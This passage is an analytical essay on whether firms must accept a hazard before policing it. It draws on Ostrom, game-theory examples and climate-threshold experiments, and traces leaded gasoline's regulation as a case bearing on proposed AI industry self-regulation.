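# Industry self-regulation when firms dispute the hazard: tobacco, fossil fuels, leaded gasoline, social media and nuclear power, and what they suggest for AI

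## What counts as self-regulation, and what does it mean to dispute a hazard?

Industry self-regulation means that competing firms set rules for their own conduct and apply them to one another. In the sixteenth century, according to *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation*, European merchants had their own system for exchanging money and goods and settling disputes, independent of any political authority. Modern examples include film ratings, advertising standards and the environmental codes that trade associations write for chemical plants. Some rules concern products that can kill people, and self-regulation is awkward there because the firms that would have to write the rules often deny or play down the danger.

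Must firms in a dangerous industry agree that the danger is real before they can regulate themselves in earnest? Makers of leaded gasoline, cigarette companies, fossil fuel producers and social media companies all disputed harms that critics traced to their products, while operators of nuclear power plants came to accept that the danger from their plants was real. The companies building the most capable AI systems now disagree in public about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe, even as some of them plan a joint standards body. The answer these histories support depends a good deal on what counts as self-regulation and what counts as a dispute.

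### Rules that firms make for one another

Lad and Caldwell (2009), in *Collaborative Standards, Voluntary Codes and Industry Self-regulation*, define self-regulation as a process in which an industry-level organisation, such as a trade association, sets and enforces rules for the firms and individuals in its industry. They divide the process into three stages: making the rules, monitoring conduct and enforcing compliance.

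One firm's internal policy falls outside this definition. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, points out that the "self" in the legal term is collective. It refers to a group constraining its members so that they behave differently from how each would alone in the market. Usage varies, and *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* also counts a single company's code of conduct as self-regulation. The narrower sense is more useful here because rivals need agreement to bind each other, while managers who want to restrain only their own company can act on their own beliefs.

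The boundary between self-regulation and government regulation is less clear. Lad and Caldwell place forms of regulation on a grid, with government involvement on one axis and industry involvement on the other. Direct regulation, in which a public agency such as the US Environmental Protection Agency writes the rules and punishes violations, is at one corner. Film ratings and advertising codes are at the opposite corner, where industry does nearly everything. Stock exchanges and airline safety are in the region where both government and industry are heavily involved.

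The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers, belongs in that last region. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes a private, not-for-profit membership organisation that is "not part of the government" but works under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The U.S. Code's section on *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC's approval for most changes to such a body's rules. It also lets the SEC add to or delete those rules on its own initiative, review and cancel the penalties the body imposes on members, and suspend or revoke the body's registration if it fails without good reason to enforce its rules. Several AI developers want an organisation on this model. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) quotes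 the law professor Andrew Tuch, who stressed that FINRA may design its rules but the SEC has to approve them.

Supervised self-regulation needs its own category because evidence from it is hard to interpret. If brokers follow a rule that FINRA wrote, either the brokers or the agency that supervises FINRA may deserve the credit. A body backed by law can also discipline a member who thinks the rule is nonsense, so that member's opinion about the hazard hardly matters.

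Few industries regulate themselves entirely without government. Lad and Caldwell note that government often serves as the enforcer of last resort, or regulatory backstop, which can punish firms that the industry's own body cannot get to comply. Ogus, surveying research on advertising and commodity exchanges, reports that self-regulators there became aggressive only when they saw a threat that public agencies would step in. So it makes sense to ask how much of the regulating each industry's firms did themselves, and how much of that they did under threat.

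### A test for whether the rules are real

Many industry codes require little in practice. *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's study of the environmental codes of US trade associations, ranks them by reliability. At the lowest level, members only declare their commitment. At successively higher levels, they establish a policy, set targets, audit their performance and publish the results. Nash also found that the codes set almost no performance standards beyond compliance with the law. Under the chemical makers' code, companies were to reduce the risks of distributing chemicals by measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company decided what was appropriate.

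Self-regulation is substantive when it passes four tests:

1. The rule costs members something. They have to spend money, or give up sales, that they would otherwise have kept.
2. Someone checks whether members comply, and does not simply take their word for it.
3. A breach has a consequence that a member would pay to avoid.
4. The hazard falls, and falls because of the rule.

An invented example shows what a code that passes all four tests looks like. Suppose ten firms make all the paint stripper sold in a country, and its vapour poisons people who use it in closed rooms. The firms' association adopts a code that bars members from selling stripper with more than 5% of the toxic ingredient. Reformulating adds 30 cents to the cost of a $10 can. A laboratory with no ties to the firms tests cans bought from shops every three months and publishes the results. A firm that fails twice loses the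 association's seal, and the two largest hardware chains stock only cans with the seal. Over five years, hospital admissions for vapour poisoning drop from 400 a year to 150, while admissions barely change in a neighbouring country where similar strippers are sold without a code.

Changing one detail of this example at a time shows how self-regulation can fail. If every member already sold stripper below the 5% limit, the rule requires no change from them. If the firms certify their own cans, there is no independent check. If the penalty for failure is a private letter from the association's chairman, a breach has no real consequence. The easiest failure to miss is a rule that firms follow but that doesn't reduce the harm. Even if the firms pay for reformulation, the laboratory tests the cans and offenders lose their seals, admissions will stay at 400 if the replacement ingredient is just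 as poisonous.

A code or body that fails most of the four tests is symbolic. One that fails one or two falls between symbolic and substantive, depending on which tests it fails.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* reviews a related idea from research on organisations, called decoupling. The term usually means a gap between the policy an organisation adopts and what its people do, which the second and third tests guard against. It can also mean that people carry out the policy faithfully but the intended result does not follow, which only the fourth test detects.

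Evidence supports the emphasis on checking and consequences. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes run by governments, industries and nonprofits, found that weak monitoring and enforcement let participating firms shirk their commitments. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* ranks a direct means of punishing non-compliance as the most important condition for an effective programme, followed by clear and impartial evaluation.

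Its main example is Responsible Care, the code that American chemical makers created after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. The industry's trade association required members to accept the code, but the programme had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish members that fell behind. Nash adds that in the early years only a hired consultant knew how much progress each member had made. Researchers who examined the programme in 1999 found that participating companies performed worse on the environment than non-participants and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. The worse performance might only mean that dirtier firms had more reason to join, but the slower cuts are harder to explain that way. The same researchers found signs of improvement after the association added third-party verification and a system for disciplining members, so whether a programme is judged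 "symbolic" or "substantive" can depend on when it is assessed.

Self-regulation also has to be judged against a particular hazard, because an industry can be strict about one danger while disputing another. If the paint stripper firms had strict, well-enforced rules against warehouse fires, those rules might pass all four tests for fire and still do nothing about the vapour.

### Four things a firm can dispute

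"The industry denied the danger" can describe several quite different positions. A maker of the invented paint stripper could take its stand at any of four levels:

1. Whether the harm exists. The firm says that people who use stripper fall ill no more often than anyone else.
2. Whether the product causes it. The firm grants that these people fall ill, and blames the glue they use in the same workshops.
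3. How large the harm is. The firm grants that its vapour can poison people, and says this happens to a handful a year who ignore the label.
4. Who must act. The firm grants that the vapour poisons hundreds of people a year, and says that users should wear masks, or that the government should set a limit for everybody, importers included.

At each level after the first the firm has conceded the point before and contests the next. A public argument can therefore look unchanged for decades while the firms' actual position moves a long way. Real disputes at the fourth level are common enough. Taha, in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accepts that AI needs guardrails and continues: "The dispute is over who writes them". (That sentence leaves open which harms he thinks the guardrails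 are for, and how bad he thinks they are.)

Acknowledgment here means a firm's public acceptance that its product or operations can cause the harm in question, which concedes the first two levels. A firm that accepts the link but disputes the numbers has acknowledged the hazard, while a firm that calls the link "not proven" has not. This is a fairly low standard, and firms that meet it may still disagree too much about the size of the harm or the responsibility for it to write a rule together.

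### What firms say and what they know

A firm's public position may differ from what its people believe. Its scientists may have concluded years ago that the vapour is poisonous while its spokesmen still blame the glue. It is then unclear whether the scientists' conclusion or the public position determines if the firm counts as "agreeing that the danger is real".

What a case proves depends on whether self-regulation requires firms to accept the hazard privately or publicly. Suppose the paint stripper firms knew of the hazard privately, denied it publicly and never adopted a serious code. If self-regulation requires private conviction, they had it, and their failure shows only that conviction is not enough. If it requires public acceptance, they never met the requirement, and their failure is what we would expect. Public acceptance is the better requirement to test, because rivals, customers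 and courts can see it and hold a firm to it. The private record still matters because it separates firms that were wrong from firms that were lying, and more information would have helped only the firms that were wrong.

An internal memo shows what its author thought, but showing that the people running the firm thought so too takes more evidence, such as board minutes, budgets or changes to the product.

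The other distinction is between an industry united in denial and one whose members are split. In a united industry, no firm acknowledges the hazard, so any joint rule against it would have to come from firms that all say there is nothing to fix. In a split industry, one or more firms publicly accept a hazard that the industry as a whole still disputes. Those firms can write a code for themselves, but they may struggle to extend it to the rest. Nash observes that trade associations depend on voluntary membership, and that a company under pressure to improve can quit. The firms that dispute the hazard then carry on as before, perhaps with a cost advantage, and the hazard falls only by the market share of the firms that accept it.

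A firm that doubts a hazard may still join a code meant to address it, because firms adopt codes for reasons that have little to do with what they believe about the danger. Nash reports that about a third of the members of the American textile makers' association adopted its environmental code, and that they tended to be suppliers to companies like The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. The association's code required very little of them, but their motive was commercial, and a commercial motive could in principle support a stricter code.

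### What would settle the question

The claim to test is that firms achieve substantive self-regulation of a hazard only if they have first acknowledged that hazard. Acknowledgment would then be a precondition, or necessary condition, for self-regulation, but it might not be sufficient to guarantee it. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, since a room can be full of air without catching fire.

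| Did the firms first acknowledge the hazard? | Did they regulate it substantively? | What the case does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Refutes it |
| Yes | No | Leaves it standing, and shows that acknowledgment is not enough |
| No | No | Fits it, without proving it |
| Yes | Yes | Fits it, without proving it |

One clear case of the first kind is enough. To count as clear, a case must meet three conditions. First, the rules must pass all four tests for the same hazard that the firms disputed. Second, the firms bound by the rules must have disputed the hazard at the first or second level, since a firm can acknowledge a hazard and still dispute its size. Third, the rules must have been the firms' own work, because compliance forced by a public agency doesn't show what firms can do by themselves.

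Cases of the third kind, in which an industry denies a hazard and does nothing about it, are the easiest to collect, but they do not by themselves show that denial prevents action. The prospect of losing its main product could lead a firm to deny the harm and, independently, to refuse a rule. Admitting the harm might then change very little. An industry that moved from denial to acceptance is more informative, provided one can tell what else changed at the same time. Usually there was also an accident, a lawsuit, a threat of legislation or some other change.

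A single counterexample would disprove the claim that firms police a danger only when they agree it exists, but it could still be true that they rarely police a danger they deny. This weaker claim may be more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on an industry's promises. A counterexample would be most interesting for showing what led firms to act without that agreement, such as pressure from a large customer, an insurer or the threat of regulation.

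## Why might firms have to agree on a hazard before they can police one another?

One reason to expect agreement to matter comes from research on people who share a fishery, a pasture or an underground water supply. Each user gains by taking more, and if they all take more the resource gives out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, examined groups of users who managed to limit themselves and groups who failed. She concluded that, where the government is indifferent, users are more likely to adopt better rules if:

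1. most of them judge that they will suffer harm unless the rules change;
2. the change would affect most of them in similar ways;
3. most of them care a good deal about being able to go on using the resource;
4. it is fairly cheap to get information, change the rules and enforce them;
5. most of them share norms of reciprocity and trust;
6. the group is small and stable.

Ostrom listed these conditions in rough order of importance, with a shared judgment of harm first and group size last, although other writers on collective action had emphasized size.

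Ostrom reasons that users immediately face meetings, legal fees and a smaller catch when they change a rule, while the benefits are spread over years and depend on what everybody else does. She expects people to accept limits when the signs of damage are clear and most users believe them. How clear the signs are depends partly on how people use the resource. Herders who milk their animals every day soon notice that a pasture is failing, while those who raise animals for meat may not notice for a long time. She also expects rules to change after a run of bad years, not good ones. By this reasoning, a product whose harm takes twenty years to appear would be among the hardest for firms to agree to limit.

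Users can also disagree because their situations differ. In southern California's West Basin, many users pumped from the same groundwater. The city of Hawthorne was upstream and could expect to have water long after others had run out. Ostrom notes that users in that position may see little benefit in limiting pumping.

Ostrom's conclusions need some care when applied to companies. She says that shared judgment makes new rules more likely, not that rules are impossible without it. Her users were also damaging something they lived on, whereas a company with a harmful product mostly injures other people. Ostrom's users have to agree that *they* will suffer if they carry on. A company can believe that about itself while denying that its product hurts anyone.

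### A reputation that rivals share

Firms in the same industry share a reputation that they can all lose. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe it as an intangible commons, because outsiders judge each firm partly by its peers. The firms use similar technology, and outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so one bad accident can make people think worse of them all. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes the same effect in the chemical industry, where share prices of companies with related operations fell in the days after each accident, no matter who was at fault.

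Firms that share a reputation have a reason to restrain one another even if they don't believe in the hazard. A company that thinks the public's fear of its product is superstition still loses sales when the public is frightened. But its belief affects which remedy it favours. A firm that accepts the danger has reason to remove it to prevent another accident, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary has reason to spend the money on persuading people. Yue and Ingram report the critics' point that an industry can improve its reputation by impressing outsiders without changing what its members do. Something like this may have happened with Responsible Care, the chemical makers' code. According to the Tuck School of Business, one firm's accident caused much smaller losses in other firms' shares after the programme began, even though its members were at first slower than other companies to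 cut toxic emissions.

Even when firms agree on the remedy, each can still free ride, benefiting from other firms' restraint without restraining itself. If five chemical companies make their plants safer, a sixth that does nothing still benefits from the industry's better reputation. Rivals also have little reason to trust each other. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, some Californian clothing firms tried to form an anti-sweatshop alliance. Yue and Ingram recount that the attempts failed because competitors suspected a commercial manoeuvre.

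Punishment can stop free riding, but an industry body has limited power to punish. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and members can always quit.

Some industries have got past these obstacles. Yue and Ingram's main case is the New York Clearing House Association, an organisation of commercial banks. Its members shared a danger because, in a panic, trouble at one bank made depositors nervous about the others. Yue and Ingram credit its success to earlier cooperation among the banks, a way of measuring what each contributed and took out, powers to inspect, punish and expel members, and a close-knit community that deterred cheating. The bankers presumably already agreed that panics happened. The case therefore shows that rivals can discipline each other over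 a danger they all recognise, but not whether they would do so if half of them thought the danger was invented.

Shared norms, as well as penalties, can keep people to a rule. Gunningham and Rees argued in 1997 that scholars had dismissed self-regulation too early, and "industrial morality" is one of the five angles from which they examined it. Ostrom's account of norms suggests how such a morality could work. People feel guilt or anxiety when they break a norm they have absorbed, and they face their group's displeasure when they break one the group shares. She notes that fishermen with small inshore boats resent the crews of big trawlers partly because the crews live elsewhere and don't drink in the same bars.

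Moral pressure probably depends more on a shared belief in the hazard than reputational pressure does. A manager of a paint stripper company who thinks the vapour is harmless will feel no guilt about selling the product and won't think less of a rival who sells it. Moral pressure may also be insufficient without formal penalties. Lenox is sceptical that shaming and peer pressure were enough in the chemical industry.

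### What disbelief changes, in numbers

In a hypothetical industry, six firms make similar products. Each can buy a safeguard for $3 million, and each safeguard cuts every firm's expected losses by $1 million, because an accident at one firm hurts them all. No firm will buy the safeguard on its own, since it would spend $3 million to save itself $1 million. If all six buy it, each spends $3 million and cuts its expected losses by $6 million, so each comes out $3 million ahead.

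Suppose the six firms sign a pact to pay. A firm that believes these figures is still tempted to cheat, because if the other five pay, it gets 5 by spending nothing and only 3 by paying. The pact therefore needs a penalty of more than 2 to deter cheating.

Now suppose one firm thinks the benefit is a tenth as large, so that each safeguard saves it only 0.1. It values all the pact's safeguards together at 0.6 but must spend 3 on its own, so it expects to lose 2.4 by taking part. If it cheats, it expects to gain 0.5 from the other firms' safeguards at no cost. Cheating therefore looks better by 2.9, and only a penalty above that will make this firm comply.

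The two penalties are close, so a body that could fine each firm 3 could get both believers and doubters to adopt the safeguard. Disbelief matters more earlier, when the firms decide whether to give any body that power. A believer has good reason to vote for a pact that binds all six firms and includes fines, because it leaves the firm 3 better off than having no pact. A doubter expects to lose 2.4 under the same pact, and nobody can force it to join a voluntary body.

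The believers could go ahead without the doubters. On the believers' own estimate of the hazard, the results would be:

| Firms that pay | Net result for each firm that pays | Gain for each firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | none left out |

Members gain from the pact only if there are four or more believers. With exactly four, each member has a reason to stay even if there is no penalty for leaving. If one leaves, the other three only break even, and if they then give up, the firm that left loses its gain of 1. With five, a member that leaves raises its gain from 2 to 4 as long as the others carry on. Lenox describes a related theoretical result, by the economists Segerson and Dawson, in which some firms stay in a programme because they fear it will otherwise fail.

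So self-regulation can still work with a few doubters, though they free-ride on the other firms. It depends on whether enough firms believe in the hazard, and in a real industry it would also depend on how big those firms are. One firm with most of the market might find the safeguard worth adopting even if no other firm did.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In that illustration every safeguard helps a little. Other hazards have a threshold level of precaution that prevents disaster, and anything less achieves little. In theory, a threshold should make cooperation easier. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries gain a great deal by staying on the safe side of a climate threshold, the threat of catastrophe can enforce their agreement, because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

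Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum (€15 in the basic version). Before buying chips, the players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

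There were ten groups in each of four versions of the game:

| What players knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss somewhere from €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold somewhere from 100 to 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both the threshold and the loss uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

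Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about where the danger began made it collapse. In the third version, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. These players proposed higher targets than the players who knew the threshold, and pledged slightly more, but 82% of them then gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of players who knew both the threshold and the loss.

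Incentives explain much of the difference. When the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That chip costs the player €1 and returns €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is earned on every chip given.

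Each chip contributed reduces the risk of catastrophe by more when the range of possible thresholds is narrower, and its benefit just equals its cost when that range is 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether behaviour changes at that width, using five ranges and 500 students. When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, no group avoided catastrophe.

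These games lasted one round, but firms deal with each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Of the groups told that the threshold was $120, 90% contributed at least that much, compared with 30% of those told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, and 70% of them contributed at least $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the gap between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

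The players in these experiments agreed about the hazard. They all knew that the catastrophe was real, how large the loss would be and how likely each threshold was, yet the groups with a wide range of possible thresholds still failed. They were uncertain about the threshold, but they all had the same vague estimate of it. Firms that disagree have different estimates, and each may be quite sure of its own. One might put the danger point at 120, another at 400, and a third might think there isn't one. None of these experiments tested that kind of disagreement, so they don't show that an industry has to agree about its hazard before it can act.

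Research that sufficiently reduces uncertainty about the hazard should help firms that are all unsure about it. It may not help firms that interpret the same evidence differently or have a reason not to be persuaded. Uncertainty and disagreement can also occur together, and a firm that privately has few doubts may find it useful to say that nobody can be sure.

The experiments show that firms could all accept a hazard and still fail to control it because they don't know how much precaution is enough. They also suggest that a dispute over the size of the harm may matter less than one might think. Players who didn't know the size of the loss cooperated very well, though even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share of the chips.

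### The threat of law

In a rival theory, firms don't need to believe in the hazard to regulate themselves. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that firms restrain themselves because they expect lawmakers to impose something more expensive if they don't. Lenox calls the prospect of government regulation the most obvious pressure on firms to regulate themselves, and notes that the American chemical makers' association gave it as one of its reasons for Responsible Care.

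Suppose the legislature is considering a law that would require the six firms to adopt the same safeguard, with permits and inspections that bring the cost to 6 per firm. Suppose also that a pact among all six would certainly prevent the law. A firm that thinks the hazard is imaginary compares the pact's certain cost of 3 with the law's possible cost of 6, so it prefers the pact if it thinks the law is more than 50% likely to pass. For the firm that puts the benefit at a tenth, the threshold is about 44%. Firms that believe in the hazard want the pact even without the threat of a law.

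The threat of regulation gives firms that doubt the hazard a reason to want a pact, but it doesn't end free riding. If restraint by five firms would satisfy lawmakers, the sixth would still rather stay out. The threat can also help with enforcement. The Tuck School of Business observes that effective programmes use possible regulation or pressure from nongovernmental organisations to help discipline their members.

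The threat of law may not fully replace belief, for two reasons. First, firms that want only to head off a law need to do only enough to satisfy lawmakers, who may settle for what they can see. Such firms have little reason of their own to care whether the harm actually falls, which is the fourth test of substantive self-regulation. Second, the prospect of government action can make people do less for themselves. Ostrom expects that once officials say a problem is theirs to solve, users who have no rules of their own will wait for the officials to act, and some will try to present the facts so that the official rules favour them. A company in that position might spend its money on lobbyists instead of developing a code.

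### Denial as an effect of interests

Firms may deny a hazard because restraint would be costly, rather than reject restraint because they doubt the hazard. In that case, their denial is a result of their interests and explains very little about why they don't police one another.

Suppose that for one of the six firms the safeguard costs 30, because the firm would have to give up its main product. Even if it accepts that the pact is worth 6 to it, joining would leave it 24 worse off, so it will refuse no matter what its scientists say about the hazard. It also has good reason to call the hazard unproven, since an admission could bring lawsuits and new laws. An outside observer could easily conclude that the firm refuses because it doubts the hazard, when it refuses because of the cost.

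Hawthorne, the upstream city in Ostrom's example, is a milder case. It was less exposed than other users, so it may have been right to see little benefit for itself in a limit. The objection about interests is more troubling because it applies to firms that know the hazard is real, and perhaps also to managers who have convinced themselves of a convenient belief.

The order of events can help show whether a company's interests or its beliefs about the hazard explain its behavior. If a company accepts that its old product was dangerous after a cheap substitute appears, although the science hasn't changed, its interests were probably driving its belief. If new evidence persuades the company while restraint is still as expensive as before, belief is a more plausible explanation.

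Cause and effect could also run in both directions. A company may begin to deny a hazard for purely commercial reasons and later be stuck with the denial, which then becomes a real obstacle to self-regulation. If the company has told a court that its product is harmless, a code that commits it to reducing the harm would help the other side's lawyers.

### What to look for in the cases

If firms police one another only over hazards they agree on, we would expect leaded gasoline, tobacco, fossil fuel and social media companies to have done nothing about the harms they disputed, or to have adopted codes that cost them little, even when lawmakers were threatening to act. The same companies could still have been strict about hazards they accepted. We would expect nuclear operators to have started policing one another only after they accepted the danger from their plants.

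If the threat of legislation is the main motive, firms should tighten their codes when legislation looks likely and loosen them when it no longer does, whatever they say about the science. An industry that denies a hazard under heavy political pressure should do more about it than one that accepts a hazard and faces no pressure. If the main motive is a shared reputation, firms should act after accidents that make the news, especially when the public can't tell one company from another. They should give less attention to slow harms that never produce a single dramatic event.

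If cost drives both belief and action, we would expect companies to admit and fix the hazards that are cheap to fix and dispute those bound up with their main product. Cost could then explain the contrast between nuclear power and the other four industries just as well as belief does. A nuclear operator can spend money on safety and keep selling the same electricity, while a cigarette company may have no safe cigarette to sell. Evidence that an industry's beliefs changed at a different time from its costs would help separate the two explanations.

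## What did the makers of leaded gasoline regulate, and what did they refuse to?

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. More compression gives more power, but part of the mixture may then ignite on its own, and the engine knocks. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. Treating a gallon would cost a penny, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). The researchers knew of other remedies. Ethyl alcohol worked just as well at 10 to 20% of the fuel, and oil companies were selling blends with benzene. But Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

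Sales of leaded gasoline began in February 1923. The next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of Exxon, formed the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive. DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it, and Standard built its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Because one joint venture controlled the supply, the partners had much less to fear from free riders than firms in most industries do. Any rule Ethyl set for the refiners who bought from it applied, in practice, to the whole industry.

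The makers of leaded gasoline accepted that its additive, tetraethyl lead, endangered workers, but for decades they disputed that it endangered the public. Workers who made the concentrated additive could go insane and die within days. Exhaust from leaded gasoline exposed everyone who lived near traffic, including children, to small amounts of lead for as long as the fuel was in use.

### Deaths in the plants

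The partners had warnings before they sold any leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, cite a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, who told the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that early production had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning. He also expected lead dust to hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked DuPont's chairman about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously. He said they had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

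Workers began to die in September 1923 at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's at Deepwater, New Jersey. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked in the tetraethyl lead unit at Bayway died, and 35 of the others developed hallucinations, tremors or other severe symptoms. The *New York Times* uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning in two years at Deepwater. Workers called that plant the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there.

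The companies' engineers understood the hazard. In September 1924, a delegation from DuPont, Standard's partner, visited Standard's plant and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential DuPont report that Kovarik quotes. The plant still kept running until men died.

In public, the companies blamed the workers, who Midgley said had ignored instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in the liquid to show that brief contact was harmless, though Rosner and Markowitz note that he had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning. This still counts as acknowledgment, because the companies agreed that the concentrated liquid could kill, even though they disputed who had to prevent the deaths.

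### The conference of May 1925

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline after Bayway. The companies' main evidence that the fuel itself was safe came from the US Bureau of Mines, which had exposed animals to exhaust and reported little danger. GM had paid for that research, and from August 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading US authority on lead, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

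The Surgeon General called a national conference for 20 May 1925. Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May, according to the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), although Rosner and Markowitz say the company announced the halt at the end of the conference. More than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health attended. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that continued development of motor fuels was essential to civilization. His side wanted proof of harm before anyone gave up the additive. Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, led the opponents, who wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it.

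Henderson also told the conference that the Surgeon General had no authority to permit or forbid leaded gasoline, although federal officials would have had full power over it if gasoline were a food (conference proceedings, 1925). The federal backstop was therefore weak, and the real threat of regulation came from cities and states.

The conference endorsed the suspension and asked for a committee of seven experts, paid for entirely from public funds, to report by January if possible.

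Ethyl's suspension was the most expensive voluntary step the companies took about exhaust, and they took it while denying that exhaust endangered anyone. This is some evidence against the claim that firms restrain themselves only over hazards they acknowledge, but it doesn't refute it. The suspension lasted only until the committee reported and set no lasting rule, and several governments had already banned the fuel in important markets.

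### What the committee found, and what it left open

The committee's investigators went to Ohio, where some users still had stocks of leaded fuel, and examined 252 men:

| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Drivers | 77 | Leaded gasoline |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded gasoline |
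| Factory workers | 61 | Heavy lead dust, for comparison |

Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group he was in. The other doctors looked for symptoms, measured lead in the men's faeces and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose specks can be a sign of absorbed lead. The two groups of drivers had practically identical results, with definite stippling in 12% of each. Garage workers who handled leaded fuel had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who didn't, but the doctors found no clear case of poisoning among them. The factory workers did have symptoms, and over 90% had stippled cells, so the methods could detect severe poisoning.

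In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled it. The committee had studied only adult men, typically with about two years' exposure, when leaded fuel was still a small part of the market. It warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. The government never carried out the follow-up.

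The committee's estimate of how much lead the public would breathe was weaker than its medical work. It relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which could find only 30% of the lead outside the engine and counted half of that in the crankcase oil. Independent measurements in the 1960s showed far more lead in city air than the committee had expected.

### Rules for workers and a limit for fuel

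In 1926 the US Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt. They would require plants to have separate ventilation systems, inspect valves and joints daily, fill containers with closed equipment, and give workers weekly blood tests for their first three weeks and regular tests after that. A plant would have to take a worker off tetraethyl lead if stippling in his red blood cells appeared suddenly or kept rising, even if he felt well, and report the number of poisonings to the state each month. Companies could mix the additive into gasoline only at main distribution centres. The draft also included a warning at the pump that the fuel was for motors only and not for cleaning.

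The regulations also set a maximum of one part of tetraethyl lead to 1,260 parts of gasoline by volume, or about 3 cubic centimetres (cc) a gallon. Only one of the leaded samples the investigators had analysed in Ohio exceeded that figure, by 12%. The limit therefore roughly matched what refiners were already doing.

The limit lasted until 1959, when the industry wanted to raise it to 4 cc. A committee advising the Surgeon General met for two days that January, and the contents list of its report (US Public Health Service, 1959) includes a memorandum on health aspects prepared by the tetraethyl lead industry. In September the Ethyl Corporation (1959) informed the acting Surgeon General that it had told its American customers they could now use up to 4 cc. Ethyl had consulted the government, but Ethyl itself gave refiners permission.

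Neither maximum restrained the typical refiner. The Ethyl Corporation's *Domestic TEL Use* (1960) reported to federal officials that the average gallon sold in 1959 contained 1.99 cc of tetraethyl lead. The lead content of American gasoline peaked in 1973 at 2.2 grams a gallon, or 2.1 cc of tetraethyl lead (at about 1.06 grams of lead per cc), still well below the 1926 limit. A maximum per gallon also doesn't limit the number of gallons sold, and by 1973 American refiners were using about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

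The four tests of substantive self-regulation give different results for the two sets of rules:

| Test | Protection of workers | Limit on lead in fuel |
|---|---|---|
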